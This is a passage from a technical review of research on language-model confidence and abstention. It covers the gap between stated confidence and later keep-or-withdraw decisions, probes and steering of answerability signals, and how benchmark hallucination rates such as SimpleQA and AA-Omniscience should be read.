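### The decision–truth gap

Kumaran's experiments also let models answer first and then decide whether to keep the answer, but they add the missing confidence signals. Besides measuring token-probability confidence, he asked each model to state its confidence before the decision, once on the ten-class scale and once as a number from 0 to 100, using prompts that did not mention abstaining.

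Each signal has an AUROC for correctness and, on the same answers, an AUROC for the decision, which measures how well it ranks kept answers above withdrawn ones. The difference between them is the decision–truth gap:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's numerical stated confidence was a good predictor of whether it would keep or withdraw its answer (AUROC 0.842) but a poor predictor of whether the answer was correct (AUROC 0.606), a gap of about 0.24.

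| Test | Model | Stated confidence, ten classes | Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | Token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
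| | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

*Decision–truth gaps with the standard abstention prompt.*

With the ten-class scale, the gap was positive in all eight combinations of model and test. With token-probability confidence, it was close to zero in six and clearly positive in two.

The standard prompt contained the same kind of cautions as the one in the four-phase study, so Kumaran repeated the experiment without them. GPT-4o then withdrew 34.6% of its SimpleQA answers, down from 72.2%, but its withdrawal difference fell only from 19.5 to 17.3 points. The gaps for the ten-class scale remained positive in all eight combinations.

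The pattern was similar for four models that reason before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. Kumaran tested them on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, and hard questions from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.08.

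These models also withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination, by 5 to 26 percentage points, but this did not always make the remaining answers much more accurate. GPT-oss-120B got only 7% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions right and withdrew 46% of its answers. About 92% of the answers it kept were wrong, compared with 93% of all its answers.

### Two explanations

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If the invented model answered exactly when its confidence was 0.5 or higher, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness would still be 0.82, because some high-confidence answers are wrong and some low-confidence ones are right. The gap would therefore be +0.18 even though the confidence values are perfectly calibrated. The model's actual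 decisions follow its confidence less closely, so the AUROC for decisions is 0.77 and the gap is −0.05.

Kumaran therefore considers two explanations. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is correct, and the model withdraws the answer when this estimate falls below a threshold. In the second, stated confidence also reflects a readiness to commit to the answer that is unrelated to whether it is right.

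Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness or also contains readiness to commit. Using token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence that an answer is correct, he fitted a straight line that predicted stated confidence from it. He then tested whether the residuals, the part of stated confidence that the line did not predict, could predict correctness or the decision to keep or withdraw the answer. He argues that they should predict neither if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate, and only the decision if it also contains readiness to commit.

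For the ten-class scale, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness, which is about chance, and 0.64 for the decision. The decision AUROC was above 0.5 in all eight combinations and ranged from 0.54 for GPT-4o to 0.77 for Gemma 4, both on SimpleQA. When Kumaran instead removed from token-probability confidence what it shared with stated confidence, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

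These results fit the second explanation, but they don't rule out the first. Suppose random noise makes the model's stated confidence in an answer too low, and the model withdraws the answer because of that low confidence. The noise has then affected the decision too, so after the subtraction it would predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found. His argument against the first explanation works only if the noise affects the report but not the judgement that the model acts on.

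Kumaran also emphasizes that the remainder's AUROC for correctness was sometimes below 0.5, meaning that a lower remainder went with a higher chance of being right. He takes this as strong evidence that the remainder is not extra information about correctness, but the subtraction itself can create the reversal. Gemma 4's numerical confidence on MMLU-Pro was nearly constant, so subtracting a multiple of token-probability confidence from it almost reversed the token-probability ranking. The AUROC for correctness was 0.79 for token-probability confidence and 0.215 for the remainder, where an exact reversal would give 0.21. The ten-class scale also has many ties, so some of its below-chance values may have the same cause.

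The experiment still shows that the model's stated confidence and its later decision share something beyond the evidence in its token probabilities. This could be readiness to commit, or errors in a self-assessment that affects both. It could also come partly from the similar prompts, because the model sees its previous answer when it states its confidence and when it decides, but not when it first answers.

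### Steering Gemma 4's decisions

Kumaran also tested whether the internal state behind stated confidence affects the decision to keep or withdraw an answer. He recorded Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, using a prompt that did not mention withdrawing it. A probe trained on these activations predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

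He then built a steering vector from the difference between the average activations on the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. He removed its component along a similar vector for token-probability confidence. He then added the result to the activations at the end of the decision prompt, or subtracted it from them, on 200 other questions.

Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 withdraw more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withdrew only about 15% of its answers to begin with. The part of the token-probability vector that was not shared with stated confidence also changed the withdrawal rate.

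This vector came from prompts without an abstention option, so the result is better evidence than the steering in the four-phase study that a direction linked to stated confidence influences the decision. But it can't settle which explanation is right, because a noisy estimate of correctness could have the same influence. The steering strength was the smallest that Kumaran found to have a reliable effect, so the size of the change doesn't measure how much this direction normally matters. The test covered only Gemma 4, because the two vectors were too similar in Gemma 3 to separate cleanly.

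### Stated confidence in 30 models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with other signals in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence in it from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option.

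On individual questions, the average correlation between stated confidence and token-probability confidence was only 0.135. When both measures were averaged within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.48. Much of this correlation arose because instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tended to have higher values on both measures than base models. Among the instruction-tuned models, the correlation between the averages was about zero.

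Instruction tuning also made stated confidence less well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.287 compared with 0.191 for base models. Criticism, praise and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised stated confidence and weakened its relationship with token-probability confidence. Telling models to report the probabilities in their final layer did not significantly improve the match between the two.

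The researchers compared average stated confidence with semantic entropy over five sampled answers on two sets of free-text questions, TriviaQA and CoQA, whose questions form a conversation about a passage. The relationship was stronger on TriviaQA than on CoQA, and usually stronger in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. A model may report 9 out of 10 for many answers with different token probabilities, which hides most of those differences. More spread-out reports tended to follow token-probability confidence more closely, although their values were also further from it.

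However, loss of information can't fully explain Kumaran's results. If a model reports the same number for many answers, its stated confidence should be worse at predicting both correctness and the later decision. In Kumaran's experiments, the ten-class scale predicted the decision about as well as, or better than, token-probability confidence in seven of eight combinations, even though it predicted correctness less well. Zhang and colleagues did not let their models withdraw answers, so we can't tell from their experiment whether stated confidence also reflects such decisions.

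Correlations between the two confidence signals don't directly measure self-knowledge either, because the signals can agree even when both are poor guides to which answers are right. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, they agreed unusually well even though accuracy was low. Both may have been responding to how familiar the names looked.

### When stated confidence is the better signal

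Stated confidence can detect errors better than token-probability confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Qwen3-32B's stated confidence had an average AUROC about 0.04 higher across four datasets. But 92% of its reports used the five most common values. Replacing the single reported number with the probabilities the model gave to the different numbers it could have reported almost eliminated this clustering and raised the AUROC by another 0.009.

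*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which token-probability confidence was the better signal for some models and tasks, and stated confidence for others. In its own preliminary tests, token-probability confidence was consistently better calibrated. However, the tests scored any output without a valid answer and confidence value as a wrong answer with full confidence, which puts stated confidence at a disadvantage if the model often gets the format wrong.

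Results also vary with the wording of the question. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use a single prompt to measure stated confidence, which assumes that other wordings would give the same result. The effects of praise and criticism in the 30-model study suggest that this assumption is often wrong.

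For reasoning models, stated confidence may be the best signal available. In Kumaran's experiments, it had a higher AUROC for correctness than token-probability confidence in four of the seven combinations where he could measure both. A reasoning model has often settled on one option by the time it answers, so the probability of that option no longer reflects earlier uncertainty. Token-probability confidence is therefore a poor stand-in for the evidence that an answer is correct, which also makes his subtraction test less informative for these models.

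### Why stated confidence can hide the gap

If stated confidence partly reflects whether the model is ready to commit, it will tend to agree with the model's decisions even when both are wrong. As an extreme case, suppose the invented model's stated confidence depended only on its decisions, at 90% for the 870 questions it answers and 10% for the 130 it skips. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag only the skipped questions, so the model would give no wrong answers to flagged questions, and its policy consistency with a penalty of 1 would be 100%. It would still give 405 wrong answers, including 238 on questions where its original five-level confidence was below 0.5.

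GPT-4o's SimpleQA results show a milder version of this. With the standard prompt, it kept 27.8% of its answers, and about 80% of those were right. By the same estimate as for the four-phase study, selecting the same share by ten-class stated confidence would give about 72% accuracy, so by that measure there again seems to be no gap. Selecting the same share by token-probability confidence would give about 86%, or roughly 78 wrong answers among those kept instead of 112. Changed answers can't explain the shortfall here, because GPT-4o was deciding about answers it had already given.

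When researchers can see only a model's stated confidence, close agreement between that confidence and the model's withdrawal of answers is weak evidence that it acts on what it knows. Disagreement is more informative if researchers compare how the two rank the answers instead of relying on a fixed confidence threshold, which can mislead when a model is underconfident.

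## Studies that read the signal from inside the model

A model's stated confidence may partly reflect its willingness to answer, which can hide the gap. Probes avoid this problem by reading the model's activations instead of asking it questions. Some of the widest reported gaps come from comparing a very accurate probe with a model that rarely abstains. However, most of these probes detect unanswerable questions, and a model can also be wrong about answerable ones.

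### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers label a set of questions, for example as answerable or unanswerable. They run the model on each question and record its activations at one layer, often at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations at that point are a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

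P(unanswerable) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x values are the activations. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels, while the language model stays the same. Researchers usually train one probe per layer, choose the best layer on a second set of questions and measure accuracy on a third.

A simpler method subtracts the model's average activations on answerable questions from its average activations on unanswerable ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

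Researchers often compare a probe's accuracy with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, but a model that abstained on every question would score 100% on that measure. Balanced accuracy is fairer because it averages the accuracy on answerable questions with the accuracy on unanswerable ones. For a model's decisions to answer or abstain, it equals the yes/no AUROC with answerability instead of correctness as the label, so chance is 50%.

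### A gap of 73 points in Llama 3.1 8B

A small 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions. About 2,300 are ordinary factual questions, and the rest have no determinable answer because they are, for example, subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A probe at layer 15 of 32 separated the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. The model appears to detect unanswerable questions but answer most of them anyway.

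The full counts suggest something else.

| Questions | Abstained | Answered | Share abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 641 | 1,696 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable | 252 | 780 | 24.4% |

The model abstained slightly more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Its decisions had a balanced accuracy of 48.5%, where chance is 50%, so they did not follow answerability.

The model's 641 abstentions may have fallen on questions it would have got wrong. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) found that a compressed version of the same model got only 42% of a sample of SelfAware's answerable questions right, so the model had good reason to abstain on many of them. But the experiment did not grade the answers, so it can't show whether the model abstained on the right ones.

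The labels for the model's behaviour may also be unreliable. A model with 3 billion parameters judged whether each response was an abstention, and the researchers agreed with all 15 of the judgements they checked by hand. However, a judge that was wrong 18% of the time would still pass such a check about one time in 20. Some responses to unanswerable questions are also hard to classify. A reply that sets out several views on a philosophical question may count as an answer, although it is a reasonable reply.

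A separate probe, trained to recognize correct abstentions, reached only 74.1%, which the researchers took as a sign that the model only weakly represents its decision to abstain. But labelling every unanswerable question as a correct abstention would score 87.5%, because it would catch all 252 correct abstentions and wrongly include 780 of the other 3,117 questions. Since the activations clearly encode whether a question is answerable, the probe probably scored low because it had so few positive examples to learn from.

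### Mathematics problems that cannot be solved

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models on SUM, a set of mathematics problems that includes some made unsolvable, for example by removing a key fact or the question itself. The models had a clear way to abstain, because the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked sufficient information.

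The researchers trained their probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, using activations sampled throughout the model's written reasoning. On new problems, a program averaged the probe's estimates as the reasoning progressed. When the average passed a threshold, the program inserted a strict prompt telling the model not to make assumptions, and to stop and say "I don't know" if anything was missing. The program could also end the reasoning early.

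| Model | Probe AUROC | Abstained on unsolvable problems, alone | With the probe and prompt | Accuracy on solvable problems, alone | With the probe and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.879 | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.912 | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.908 | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.925 | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
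| Qwen3-14B | 0.936 | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Abstention rose sharply in every model, with little loss of accuracy. The same probes reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.97 on UMWP, a set of easier word problems.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often the models abstained on solvable problems, so the balanced accuracy of the models' decisions is unknown. Even if the models never abstained on solvable problems, it would be only 58% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 77% for Qwen3-14B. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes classified more than 80% of problems correctly. Unlike in the SelfAware experiment, there seems to be a gap between what the probes can detect and when the models abstain.

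The gap is smaller when measured in wrong answers. R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 27.8% of the unsolvable problems and reached the 10,000-token limit without answering on another 55.3%. The probe and prompt together reduced the first share to 15.7% and the second to 23.4%.

Liu and colleagues base the title's claim that the models err "knowingly" partly on interrupting their reasoning. At many points, they asked the model to answer immediately or to explain why the problem was unanswerable. Models that later failed to abstain often said "I don't know" at some point and gave correct explanations. But interrupting a model repeatedly gives it many chances to say "I don't know", and asking it to explain why a problem is unanswerable tells it that the problem is unanswerable.

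The probes avoid these objections, but they use activations from reasoning in which the model may already have written that information is missing. A program that used only the text might do nearly as well. Liu and colleagues tested something similar. They asked for interim answers and inserted the strict prompt whenever the model replied "I don't know". This raised abstention to 53.1% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 74.3% in Qwen3-14B, close to the probe's results. The probe had a large advantage only in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (73.9% against 41.6%), though asking for interim answers usually reduced accuracy on solvable problems slightly more than the probe did.

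Liu and colleagues don't report results for inserting the strict prompt on every problem or on randomly chosen problems. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the rise in abstention came from using the probe to pick the right problems and how much came from the prompt's wording.

### What the labels can teach a probe

Researchers train the probe on thousands of labelled examples, but the model receives none when it decides whether to answer. The probe may therefore combine information that the model has never connected with answerability. High probe accuracy shows that someone with labels can use the activations to predict whether a question is answerable, but it doesn't show that the model has recognized this.

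A probe can also learn the topic or wording of the questions. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources. Wagner trained a classifier on the words of the questions alone, without a language model, and it separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.87. Much of the probe's success on Llama 3.1 8B could therefore come from recognizing the style of philosophical or trivia questions.

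A model's activations can also be informative when it did not write the answer. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), one model read answers that other models had written from a set of documents. Probes on the reading model's activations detected answers that the documents did not support, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. This signal may reflect an ability to check text rather than anything specific to the model's own knowledge. The training and test labels also followed the same annotation rules, so a probe could have learned those rules instead of whether the documents supported an answer.

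### Answerability is not correctness

Wagner compared answerability and correctness using the same signals and questions. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered balanced samples from SelfAware. Wagner then trained small classifiers on the activations at the end of the prompt and on two measures based on the token probabilities of the answer.

| AUROC for | Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
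|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Activations | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Answerability | Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | Activations | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Correctness | Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Activations are far better than token probabilities at identifying unanswerable questions. Neither signal is consistently better at predicting whether an answer is correct. Token probabilities did better in the two smallest models, activations did much better in the largest, and the differences in the other two are small. These figures are imprecise because the models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right. For Gemma's activations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.76.

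To test whether an answerability probe also detects errors, Wagner trained one on only unanswerable questions and answerable questions that the model got right. The probe separated answerable questions that the model got wrong from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but from correctly answered ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. It scored answerable questions much the same whether the model got them right or wrong, so its accuracy on unanswerable questions is poor evidence that the model knows when it is wrong.

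In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted whether the model would refuse or make up an answer 7.4 percentage points better than the wording of the question did. They predicted correctness at most about 3 points better than the best method based on the questions themselves, which is within the noise. The paper's explanation is that the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its activations must contain that information at some point, whereas correctness also depends on the world, so the model need not represent it.

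Wagner repeated the answerability test on CREPE, a set of questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. Because all the questions come from the same forum, their wording is a weaker clue to whether they are answerable, and the classifier that used only words had an AUROC of 0.59.

| Signal on CREPE | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on token probabilities | 0.50–0.58 |
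| Asking the model whether the question's assumptions are sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Probe trained on activations | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.74–0.78 |

The activations still contain more information than the model's answers to direct questions, but the advantage is modest. Most of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware was specific to that dataset.

Wagner also used the CREPE probe to change the model's behaviour and, unlike Liu and colleagues, included a random comparison. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B challenged none of 120 false assumptions. When instructed to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the questions whose assumptions were sound. When only the 35% of questions that the probe ranked as most likely to contain a false assumption came with that instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and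 14% of the sound ones. Giving the instruction on a random 35% produced rates of 26% and 20%, so the probe was better than chance at selecting which questions to challenge.

Precision, usually defined as the share of challenges aimed at false assumptions, rises from 56% to 75% when there are equal numbers of sound and unsound questions. This is a smaller improvement than the roughly threefold gain Wagner describes.

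### Confidence signals without labels

Researchers may not need a probe to detect wrong answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) used the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, which requires no graded examples. This average predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86 across six models on short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Trained probes had a similar range in the larger models that Wagner tested, although the questions were different.

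Asaria and colleagues then trained each model to say "I'm not sure" on the questions it had been least confident about, and to repeat its original answer on the rest. They compared this with training that used graded answers to decide which questions the model should abstain on. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong on 700 new questions, at roughly matched coverage.

| Model | AUROC of confidence | Before training | Trained with graded answers | Trained on confidence alone | Coverage after training on confidence |
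|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.82 | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.76 | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The two methods gave similar results, but the test could easily have missed a real difference. At 8% coverage, Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 56 questions, so the margin of error on its 28.6% is about 12 points. The results show more clearly that training can teach a model to act on a confidence signal that was already available, without the model learning which of its answers were wrong.

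The signal does not detect errors made with high confidence. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions received a wrong answer with confidence too high to be flagged. That figure must come from a looser cut-off than the one in the table, where wrong answers never exceed about 7% of all questions.

Some methods use activations without training a probe. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the activations as the model processes a question. It uses the result to adjust a confidence score based on token probabilities, and a rule outside the model withholds answers that score below a cut-off. On average across six datasets, 75% of the remaining answers were correct. The method still needs labels, because its guarantee on the share of correct answers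 depends on a set of graded examples.

### Control labels and transfer to new data

A sound probe study has to show that the probe hasn't simply memorized its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training an identical probe on random labels. Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of this control probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe used the property of interest or something unrelated.

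Tests that use random labels can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, and one method still learned these labels with 74% accuracy. Activations identify the word, so a method that extracts information well can learn the random labels too and look unselective.

A probe can show high selectivity on random labels and still rely on topic or wording. For example, one that relied entirely on the style of SelfAware's questions would fail on random labels and so appear highly selective. A better control shuffles the real labels within groups that share the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control on probes that could have succeeded just by recognizing a step's position in the model's reasoning. Shuffling labels among steps at the same position lowered the probes'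 AUROC by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the original probes must have used more than position.

For answerability, researchers could shuffle labels among questions on the same topic and from the same source. Shuffling would change nothing on SelfAware if every question from a given source has the same label. Researchers can't separate answerability from source with such a dataset, whichever probe they use.

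Results often get worse when a method is tested on a new dataset. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) used four datasets of questions about a passage that might not contain the answer. On datasets other than the one it was trained on, an ordinary probe caught 30.2% fewer unanswerable questions on average. The drop was only 7.4% for a method that uses the difference between average activations, perhaps because it is less able to fit the peculiarities of one dataset.

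Transfer is stronger evidence when the new questions differ more from the original ones. Liu and colleagues' test of transfer from SUM to UMWP is fairly easy because both contain defective mathematics problems. Wagner's SelfAware probes had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, which suggests a weak shared signal. *Dr. No* (2026) similarly found that, in vision-language models, internal features for unanswerable questions worked mainly when the image, question and answer options contradicted one another.

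### Changing the signal

Even a probe that passes these checks may detect information that the model doesn't use. Researchers test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the model abstains more or less, as in the steering experiments on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

Lavi and colleagues added their direction to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. At the greatest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting the direction lowered the rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction affects abstention, but it could represent either a judgement that the passage lacks the answer or a tendency to say "unanswerable". Lavi and colleagues chose it from many candidates because it raised the probability of that word the most, so they were bound to find some effect on abstention.

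Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence for a general tendency to abstain. They built separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and unsafe requests, using pairs of questions with the same template to limit differences in wording. Steering with the direction for one kind also affected abstention on the others, so the directions must have something in common.

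Whether steering works can depend on the prompt. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), steering the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B towards abstention raised its abstention rate on control questions from 0% to 1% with a standard prompt, and from 11% to 54% with a prompt that gave it guidance. If an intervention fails with one prompt, that is therefore weak evidence that the signal has no influence on behaviour.

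In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce the decision to answer or abstain. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they compared the scores of the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. The higher score matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. They then put an adjustable gate on each part of the network and tuned the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on unanswerable ones. The parts whose gates resisted pressure to open or close made up about 5% of the network in a typical model.

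Nguyen and colleagues found that the parts of a model that promote answering tended to come in earlier layers and the parts that promote abstaining in later ones. They conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the later correction is too weak. But on held-out questions, the models favoured answering on 29.6% of the unanswerable questions and abstaining on 32.0% of the answerable ones, and a weak correction can't explain the second figure. Strengthening the parts that promote abstaining lowered the first figure to 19.7% but raised the second to 41.5%. This mostly shifted the criterion for abstaining, with little sign that the models got better at choosing which questions to answer.

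A small classifier trained on the activity of these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81.4% of the questions, compared with 69.2% for the models' own preferences and 69.4% for a classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen parts. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. These figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions that were answered fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%, so most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions. The experiment did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. Finding the parts of a network that respond to those would require gates tuned on correctness instead of answerability.

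## Wrong-answer and abstention rates of released models

Outsiders can't read the activations of most commercial models, so much of the evidence about them comes from public benchmarks. Graders mark each response as correct, wrong or an abstention, usually without measuring the model's confidence. The results show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained, but rarely whether the model had any sign that the answer was wrong.

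### One rate, two kinds of model

A common measure is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calls this the hallucination rate. The model in the invented example gave 465 correct answers, 405 wrong ones and 130 abstentions, so its rate is 405 out of the 535 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 75.7%. The rate is easy to misread as the share of its answers that were wrong, which is 405 out of 870, or 47%.

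Two very different models can produce these counts. One has a 53.4% chance of being right on each question, is equally confident in every answer, and skips 130 questions at random. The other has a confidence of 1 in all its right answers and 0 in all its wrong ones, but still gives 405 of the wrong ones.

| Invented model | Rate | AUROC of confidence | Skipped questions it would get right | Score with a penalty of 1 | Best possible score |
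|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell its errors from its correct answers | 75.7% | 0.5 | about 69 of 130 | 60 | about 69 |
| Can tell, and answers anyway | 75.7% | 1 | 0 of 130 | 60 | 465 |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

The first model could gain only nine points, and only by answering more questions, while the second could gain 405 by abstaining when it has no confidence in its answer.

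The rate also depends on accuracy. A model that skips 13% of questions at random has a rate of 77% if it would get half of all questions right, but only 40% if it would get 90% right. The more accurate model makes fewer errors, but its abstentions still count in the denominator, even though most are on questions it would have got right. A falling rate may therefore reflect better knowledge without any change in how the model decides when to abstain.

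### SimpleQA and its successor

OpenAI's SimpleQA, an early test of this kind from 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. A grader model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to a summary titled *SimpleQA*, two people had to agree on every answer, and about 3% of the questions still contain errors.

*SimpleQA Failure Analysis* describes the benchmark's combined score as the harmonic mean of two shares, correct answers among all questions and correct answers among those attempted. This simplifies to

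F = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + questions attempted)

The invented model scores 49.7%, slightly below the 50% it would get by answering everything. It would score highest, 53.3%, by answering only when its confidence is 0.3 or higher. In general, one more answer raises F if its chance of being right is above half the current score. Abstaining can therefore raise F, but never when a model is more than 50% confident.

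Google later derived a revised set, SimpleQA Verified. Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of its questions correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for that model. The summary also covers ECLeKTic, a multilingual test based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview got 12.1% of those questions wrong and was unsure on 55.2%, which the summary calls "well-calibrated rather than overconfident". These counts can't show calibration because, if the remaining responses were correct, a model that skipped 55.2% of the questions at random and got 73% of the others right would have the same results.

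### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the tested models answer them without search or other tools. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer cancels out a correct one. The prompt includes only the statement that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, not the size of the penalty.

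Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), launched in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. For GPT-5.5, Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 57% in April, and the newsletter writer karozieminski gives a rate of 86%.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as share of answers |
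|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

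*Several values are calculations from rounded figures. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.*

Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was less than a third of GPT-5's because it answered far fewer questions. A slightly larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. It also knew less, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many of the skipped questions it would have got right, so these results don't show that it chose badly which questions to answer.

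Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions it answered. If it had skipped questions at random, it would also have got about 93% right when answering every question. That is hard to believe when the highest accuracy of any model on the test is 68%, so Carbon must have been fairly good at choosing which questions to skip. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on about 76% of the questions it answered, and it skipped few. It could conceivably have got 76% right when answering every question, so its results don't rule out random abstention.

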